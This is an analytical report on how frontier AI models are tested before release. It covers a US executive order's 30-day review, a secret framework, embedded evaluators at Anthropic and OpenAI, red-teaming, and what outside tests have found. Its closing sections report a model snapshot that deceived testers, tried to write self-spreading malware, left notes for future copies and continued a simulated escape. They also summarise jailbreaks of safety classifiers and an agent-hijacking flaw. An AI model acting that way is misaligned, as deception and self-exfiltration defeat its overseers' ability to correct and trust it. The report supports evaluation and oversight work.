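| | CAISI's agreements | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | NSA director, with several departments |
| Subject | National-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Advanced cyber abilities |
| Models | Those a company agrees to share | Those above a classified threshold |
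| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. That draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, would have given the government up to 90 days. It contained the same ban, word for word, on reading the scheme as licensing.

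The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Accounts differ on who changed his mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry worried a voluntary review would become a de facto licence. The Washington Post also named Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. One person told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

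But days before the cancelled ceremony, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

Twelve days later Trump signed a text that "virtually mirrors" the draft, LaCasse writes in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, except that the window is 30 days instead of 90. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14 days, so 30 looks like a compromise much closer to their figure than to the draft's. A shorter window reduces the disadvantage for companies that take part, which release their models later than those that don't, and three months is a long time in this market. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who counted six model releases in one recent three-month span. With a 90-day window, the government could have had all six in its queue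 at once, compared with about two under a 30-day window if the releases were evenly spaced. For an agency with few staff, the cut may also have made the reviews more practical.

### The framework nobody may copy

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. A White House official said that the framework was complete by then and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework at the White House with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration did not let them photograph or scan the document, so they have been working largely from memory.

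Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. The framework covers closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks. It apparently defines neither condition clearly. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies would review the model. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release, which would make the findings more likely to still apply at launch.

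The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a big gap, because a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model after release can add a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Pre-release testing therefore matters more for open models. The exclusion has a political logic, because Nvidia and others have lobbied for open models, and a review of only American open models would not cover the Chinese ones that lead the field. CAISI can still test the Chinese models after release, as part of its work on foreign models.

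Axios found in September that the framework also gives companies no process for publicly reporting real incidents that their models cause before release. That omission looked worse after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The White House also had not told people in the industry how a company should approach the government or who would get access to the company's model.

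Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group also wanted to know the scheme's legal basis and who takes part, Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. A first release in mid-September ran to 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

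On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the letter, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. Even so, the index gives some facts away:

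- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July 2026.
- The record that the government offers as its answer on legal authority is a draft executive order of 24 May, written between the cancelled ceremony and the signing.
- The other 28 records are emails, and one letter, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

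The last item shows that the scheme is in use and that the government was clearing partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. The index does not show how many models the emails concern or whose they are.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to follow. The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. In October the government relied partly on Exemption 1 of the act, which protects classified national-security information. Either the August description was incomplete or officials classified some of the text later. By early November the framework was still unpublished and, as far as Bot Mutiny could find, no court had ruled on the point.

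### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a narrower criticism in October 2026. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, so nobody with the right expertise is placed to notice a badly designed benchmark. Under the order, however, several departments build the benchmark together, and it is unclear whether the director's "determination" means the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both. Liu's reading is still a natural one, and the people the director must consult all work for the same president.

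Cyber tests are easy to get wrong, as the trouble with o1's tool calls showed, and outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark for mistakes. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, while one set too low would delay harmless models and waste the reviewers' time.

Liu proposes having federally funded research and development centres assess the models. These are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time to a 30-day window, but Liu thinks the delay is manageable.

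The proposal is sensible and would probably catch technical mistakes, but it would do less to ensure independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which also holds the contracts on which several of these centres depend. A laboratory that disagreed with the NSA's verdict would be privately disagreeing with its main customer.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems the easier reform, since the criteria need not reveal how the tests work. It may also matter more to businesses. A bank that gets a model weeks before its rivals can find and fix its own weaknesses first, and at present a rejected bank could not find out which criteria it had failed to meet.

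### The case for secrecy and for voluntary testing

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Published test questions could end up in training data, and a published cyber threshold would reveal to hostile states which abilities worry the NSA. A public list of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations hold an unreleased model. The government also says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies supplied for national-security purposes.

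None of this applies very well to the rest of the seven pages. Rules on how to request a review, which offices take part, how long they have and what happens to the model afterwards could be public without helping a hacker. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes the White House as answering that it has no duty to broadcast a document merely because it is unclassified. Having no duty to publish the rules is not a reason to keep them from smaller developers, who might have to follow them one day.

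Nothing known about the framework supports Allen's claim that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, and the order rules out compulsory approval. A stronger concern is that companies might not feel free to decline a voluntary review, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the technology for "any lawful purpose". If the terms are secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the government treated two companies alike. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, calls secret terms known only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption".

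The argument for keeping reviews voluntary starts from the fact that companies were already cooperating. Sacks reportedly told Trump this in May, adding that any federal process could slow American developers and help China. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day window would be a real burden, that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favour some firms, and that a voluntary scheme can become the model for a compulsory one. They still think a mild scheme is worth having, because without one the government will seek access anyway, through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has called that situation "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect that if a serious AI-driven cyberattack came first, it would lead to worse rules written in a panic.

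I find their argument persuasive as a case for having an order, but much weaker as a defence of what the administration then did with it. Settled rules were supposed to replace private arrangements, but no one outside the August meeting can tell the two apart.

Voluntary testing also depends on companies wanting it, and they now have other ways to show they are careful. Signatories of the White House accord of September 2026, for instance, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil-rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that only a government can bring classified knowledge to the testing.

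### UK AISI and the question of who goes first

UK AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model either, but it has been in a stronger position than CAISI in most other ways. It has about eight times CAISI's funding, tests for more kinds of risk than the American order covers, and kept publishing in 2026, when CAISI stopped.

In September 2026, however, Anthropic declined to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reported. Press reports that month also described a US request to test first. Anthropic, an American company, could agree to the US request and refuse the UK institute without breaking the law in either country.

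Trump's order doesn't mention Britain, but its sequence of access could lead to such a conflict. The US government gets its 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". A foreign institute has to wait if it counts as one of these partners, and otherwise may have no role in the scheme before the model is public. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not answer several requests.

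The US government has reasons to want to test first. Each extra copy of a powerful unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak, and an American agency may want to know what a model can do before any foreign government does, even a friendly one. But testing in turn is slow. If the Americans used all 30 days and the British then wanted 20 working days, the developer would face about two months of testing and would be tempted to drop the second round. In 2024 the two institutes avoided this by running their tests of Sonnet and o1 in parallel.

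Testing by both institutes also produced better evidence, because it showed that o1 looked strong on CAISI's cyber challenges but unremarkable on UK AISI's. If the US now tests alone and doesn't share the results, Britain will lose early warning about models that its banks and hospitals will be using within weeks, and everyone else will lose the only government report they were likely to see.

### Cooperation among national institutes

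The 2024 joint tests grew out of an agreement that the US and British governments signed in April that year to develop tests together. A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the new names of the British and US institutes, this one drops the word "safety".

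For its first joint exercise, the network chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released for anyone to download. Institutes could therefore take part without a company's permission or an agreement with a developer. Members ran the same kinds of test in different places and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two countries may therefore report different scores for the same model because they used different prompts or settings. Much of the network's later work, including its 2026 paper on automated evaluations, is meant to remove such differences.

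Shared methods let a government that may get only a week with a model start with tasks and software that another institute has already checked. They also make it easier for a small institute to judge a large one's claims. But agreeing on methods does not give any member access to an unreleased model. Most of the leading developers are American, so the other members still depend on those companies' consent and, since June 2026, perhaps also on whom the US government considers a trusted partner.

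## What part do independent evaluators, academics and civil-society groups play?

Non-government testers have no more legal right to see an unreleased model than CAISI or UK AISI does. Each developer decides what access to offer them, and some groups get much more than others. By late 2026, a few specialist evaluators had staff working inside AI companies. Academics mostly got short paid contracts or access to models already on sale, and civil-society groups were invited to occasional events.

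### Independent evaluators

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. But until recently, many evaluators got only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late. Developers use their models internally long before they sell them, so a model could do serious damage inside the company during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by querying the model. Apollo's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

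Apollo and others want embedded assessors, who work inside the company with something close to an employee's access. METR took a step toward this with a pilot in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared leaks to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work. By 8 October the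 talks with Anthropic had loosened.

#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it. The article adds that METR staff working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

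Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two organizations set in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

These are the best terms Anthropic offers, and METR is the only evaluator that has them. The company is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and are free to publish, subject to redactions. METR's tier adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic has said it will consider moving SecureBio up after the review.

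#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes four pilots. OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on the scope of each pilot separately.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practice | About that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
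| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and records | Transluce controls the text; redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
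| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In the METR row, reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that makes tools for studying how models work internally.

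None of this amounts to employee-like access, as Transluce says of its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

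In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points to a larger gap: none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the evaluators are good choices and the investigations worthwhile, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it.

Three of the conditions deserve more attention than the length of the pilots.

Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, and the logs are outside Apollo's scope, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI confirms it. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, and Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to attest, but it still relies on the company to confirm testimony against itself. The rule came a month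 after OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. All three had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, but employees will probably remember them when deciding whether to speak frankly to an assessor.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This is a severe limit for testing before release, because every model is internal-only until its developer releases it. If Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI but could not warn the public. It will also send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which hears disputes about access and redactions.

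OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part, and can screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. That is a fair objection to the word "independent". But any company would want to vet people with access to its most valuable files, and Transluce promises to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

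#### Who pays

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. METR's donors include UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

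Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, and the same Tom's Hardware article reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it would have an obvious interest in not embarrassing a partner. Goodfire has a similar problem with OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

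#### Redaction in practice

METR spent about 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

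Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement, which also explains that this work was separate from the embedded arrangement. The safety argument is a real one, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make it too, and readers who can't see the redacted passages can't tell which motive decided each cut.

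Redaction does more harm in a field without settled methods. A financial auditor applies an agreed standard, so a reader can accept the verdict without seeing the client's books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is therefore premature. If she is right, an evaluator's report is closer to an expert opinion than an audit, and readers need the evidence to judge it.

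Still, METR's record is decent evidence that an unpaid evaluator can contradict the company it evaluates. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support it. One problem was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

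### Academics

Academics test unreleased models mainly as hired individuals. In September 2023 OpenAI turned its one-off recruitment for GPT-4 into a standing Red Teaming Network, whose members it pays and calls on when it needs their expertise. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, and many sign confidentiality agreements. Members may therefore be unable to publish about models they influenced, which is awkward for academics because their careers depend on publishing.

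Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run researcher access programmes, which give approved researchers free credit for querying their models. The credit makes large experiments affordable, but it normally covers the same released models that paying customers use, so the research starts after launch.

Academics who want to test a product without the company's permission face other obstacles. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what red-teamers try to do, and the company can close their accounts. The image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model would reproduce frames from well-known films. American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises access to a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which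 bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a professor for jailbreaking a chatbot, but a university lawyer may still advise against the project.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them a fair appeal. The technical promise may matter more day to day, because losing an account stops a study at once.

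Longpre and colleagues propose that protection depend on conduct, so that attackers couldn't get it just by calling themselves researchers. Anyone who harmed users or published a dangerous exploit without warning would lose it. They also suggest letting universities or another independent body vet researchers in advance, so that a company doesn't choose its own critics. This seems workable, since software companies have run similar schemes for security researchers for years. OpenAI, for example, invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities and pays bounties for some of them. But outside researchers also study problems other than security flaws, and a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men might not count as a vulnerability report.

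Changing the law has been slower. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from section 1201. It reasoned that the researchers' main difficulty was the companies' terms of service, which the statute doesn't control. That left it to the companies to permit such research. Even a generous safe harbour would not help much with testing before release, because it protects people who test products they can already access.

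Universities also take part through the NIST AI Consortium, which began in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members from industry, academia and civil society. Members work on shared measurement methods and guidance, including guidance for red-teaming, but membership doesn't give them access to unreleased models. The consortium's priorities can also change with the government. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST sought and added reducing "ideological bias" as a priority.

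### Civil-society groups and the public

People likely to suffer a harm may recognise it when experts don't. Developers and researchers have three main ways to draw on that knowledge, and NIST classifies such public feedback in its own way.

A focus group brings a few people together to try a system and discuss what they see. Gadiraju, Kane, Dev and colleagues (2023) ran 19 of them for *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a dialogue model about disability and marked up its answers. The participants rarely called the answers toxic but objected to subtler patterns, such as stories that treat disabled people as an inspiration to others or as waiting for an able-bodied rescuer. A slur filter would have missed nearly all of this. Focus groups are good at showing developers what to look for, but a sample of 56 people is too small to measure how often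 a fault occurs in ordinary use.

Community testing lasts longer than a focus group and happens closer to real conditions. Members of a community use the system for their own purposes or in their own language and record what goes wrong. Regional exercises on bias work in a similar way. Community testing also costs more than a focus group, because somebody has to train and pay the participants and sort their reports.

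Mass exercises bring in far more people for a short time. The best-known one took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI organised it with White House support. Participants had 50 minutes each at a laptop to attack eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, without knowing which model was which. They chose among 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit-card number or getting the model to state something false, and judges awarded points. One student got a model to agree that 9 + 10 = 21, at first by telling it this was an inside joke.

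The 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations, and judges accepted 2,702 of them, about 15%, as successful. This percentage doesn't measure how often the models fail, because people chose their own challenges, had little time, and gave up or moved on as they liked. The exercise did let thousands of newcomers test the models, and it produced attacks from people whom companies would not have hired. It hardly counts as pre-deployment testing, since the public could already use most of the models or closely related ones.

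In October 2024 NIST and Humane Intelligence held a smaller, better-focused exercise over two days at a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 red-teamers, some of whom had qualified through an open online round, attacked four kinds of system, including Meta's Llama model and a tool for making video avatars. They used NIST's Generative AI Profile to decide what counted as a harm. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that some of the profile's risk categories were too loosely defined to use. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the event but never published it. Testing the guidance was at least as useful as testing the models, but without the report, the companies and agencies that rely on the profile could not learn from the results.

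Inviting the public to test a model can also lead to disputes. In November 2024 a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to everyone for a few hours in protest. They complained that the company was getting unpaid testing and favourable publicity from hundreds of artists while it decided which of their videos they could share. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback. Both statements can be true. The artists were in effect testers, but the programme also served as marketing, and OpenAI had not decided which purpose came first.

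### Are these testers independent?

Critics raise two connected objections, the first of which is about money and selection. The developer chooses its evaluators and decides what they see, and a contract that Reuters saw lets a company stop the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator that wants more work has a reason to soften its criticism. Refusing payment helps but doesn't remove the problem, because METR and Transluce still need the companies' permission to do their work.

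Red-teaming can also be for show. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examines industry cases and a large body of research. The researchers found little agreement on what an exercise is for, which version of a system to attack, who should do it and with what resources, or what should happen to the results. A company can therefore gather some experts for an afternoon and call it red-teaming, without having to tell anyone what changed. Feffer and colleagues think the method can be valuable inside a company, but that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on theatre. They propose questions to answer before and after an exercise, including what the team could access and how the developer dealt with what it found.

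Defenders of letting developers choose and pay their evaluators can argue that companies in most industries do the same with auditors, that few people have the skills to test a frontier model, and that an evaluator's reputation matters more to it than any single contract. METR's criticisms of Anthropic support the last point. But the comparison with auditors is weaker than it looks, because there is good evidence that auditors skew their findings in favor of the companies that pay them.

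*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, chosen at random, the experimenters assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

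This is the best argument for pooled funding in AI testing. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would assign evaluators and check a sample of their work. The experiment made all these changes at once, so pooling the money while still letting companies choose their evaluators might achieve much less. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI, because two good teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas a measurement of chimney smoke has a right answer. Developers would also have to open their most secret systems to a team they didn't pick.

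Accreditation would ease that last difficulty. If an independent body checked evaluators' competence, security and conflicts of interest, developers would have less reason to vet individual staff themselves, as OpenAI does now. Laws on auditors may eventually require accreditation. But a body set up too early could make today's unreliable methods the standard, and large consultancies could find it easier to qualify than small nonprofits with sharper critics on their staff.

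The easiest remedy is to publish the terms evaluators work under, and some evaluators have started doing so. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Published terms don't make an evaluator independent, but they let outsiders see how dependent it is. The criticism of OpenAI's pilots in November was so specific because the evaluators had disclosed the conditions.

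### Who is consulted least

Civil-society groups and the general public appear to play the smallest part in testing before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said the outside organisations that tested its o3 model before launch were the US and British government institutes and three specialist labs, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI's outside assessments of GPT-5 were just as technical. The assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 are nonprofit evaluators and commercial firms, none of them a civil-rights, disability or consumer organisation.

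This evidence has limits. The survey asked about risk areas and gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples, which would lead respondents to think first of government institutes and technical labs. OpenAI's answer also mentioned outside experts with early access, some of whom may have come from advocacy groups. Developers can also consult people without reporting it. Individual academics were among the outside experts who tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The larger public exercises have mostly tested products already on the market. At that stage, a community group that finds a problem can ask the company to fix the model, but it can't help decide whether the model is ready for release.

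## What have outside tests found, and have they changed releases?

Outside tests have led developers to fix models and safeguards before release, but no published case shows a test stopping a launch. The table sorts the cases published as of early December 2026 by their effect on the release.

| Effect | Published cases | Did an outside test cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix before release | GPT-4 (2023); Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic's jailbreak filters (all 2025) | Yes for the safeguards, partly for the models |
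| Narrower release | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6, Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 (all 2026) | No published result shows it |
| Release stopped before launch | None | Not applicable |
| Model withdrawn after launch | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Yes, but the test came after the launch |

### Fixes before release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo used invented scenarios in which the model could reach a goal by deceiving the people it worked for. The snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the lie under further questioning. In a few runs it tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked and that the snapshot wasn't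 capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published that advice in its system card for the Claude 4 models, along with its reply. The snapshot had a severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, which Anthropic had not yet corrected, and most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic thought these two factors explained most of the result, but not all, and called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It released a later version of the model.

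Anthropic's own staff had already noticed much the same behaviour, so Apollo may only have confirmed a problem that the company was going to fix anyway. Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It based its belief that the final model behaved much like its other released models on similar scenarios that it ran itself. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* includes excerpts from two transcripts, so readers can see some of the raw behaviour.

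Late findings are hard to act on. In another set of invented scenarios, Anthropic's staff told Claude Opus 4 that it had already copied itself off the company's servers, and the model usually continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this so late that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". The company released the model because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop a real one.

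Safeguards are easier to change. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI let the institute use prototypes of its safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and test without risking an account ban. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the small models that screen inputs and outputs.

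OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. The institute could still find attacks that beat the whole system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker along the way. The paper also acknowledges that the institute had help no attacker would get. Some of the dozen weaknesses were therefore less urgent than they would seem from the total alone.

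Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, CAISI and UK AISI similarly tested several versions of the classifiers it uses to block jailbreaks. The testers kept finding ways around the classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic patched most of the weaknesses one at a time, but one attack that worked on a wide range of harmful requests led it to restructure the safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This is probably the largest change a developer has publicly credited to a government tester.

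Early access doesn't guarantee that testers will find flaws before release, however. CAISI received ChatGPT Agent before its release and used that time to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released product and found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought that nobody could exploit them, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

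### Narrower releases

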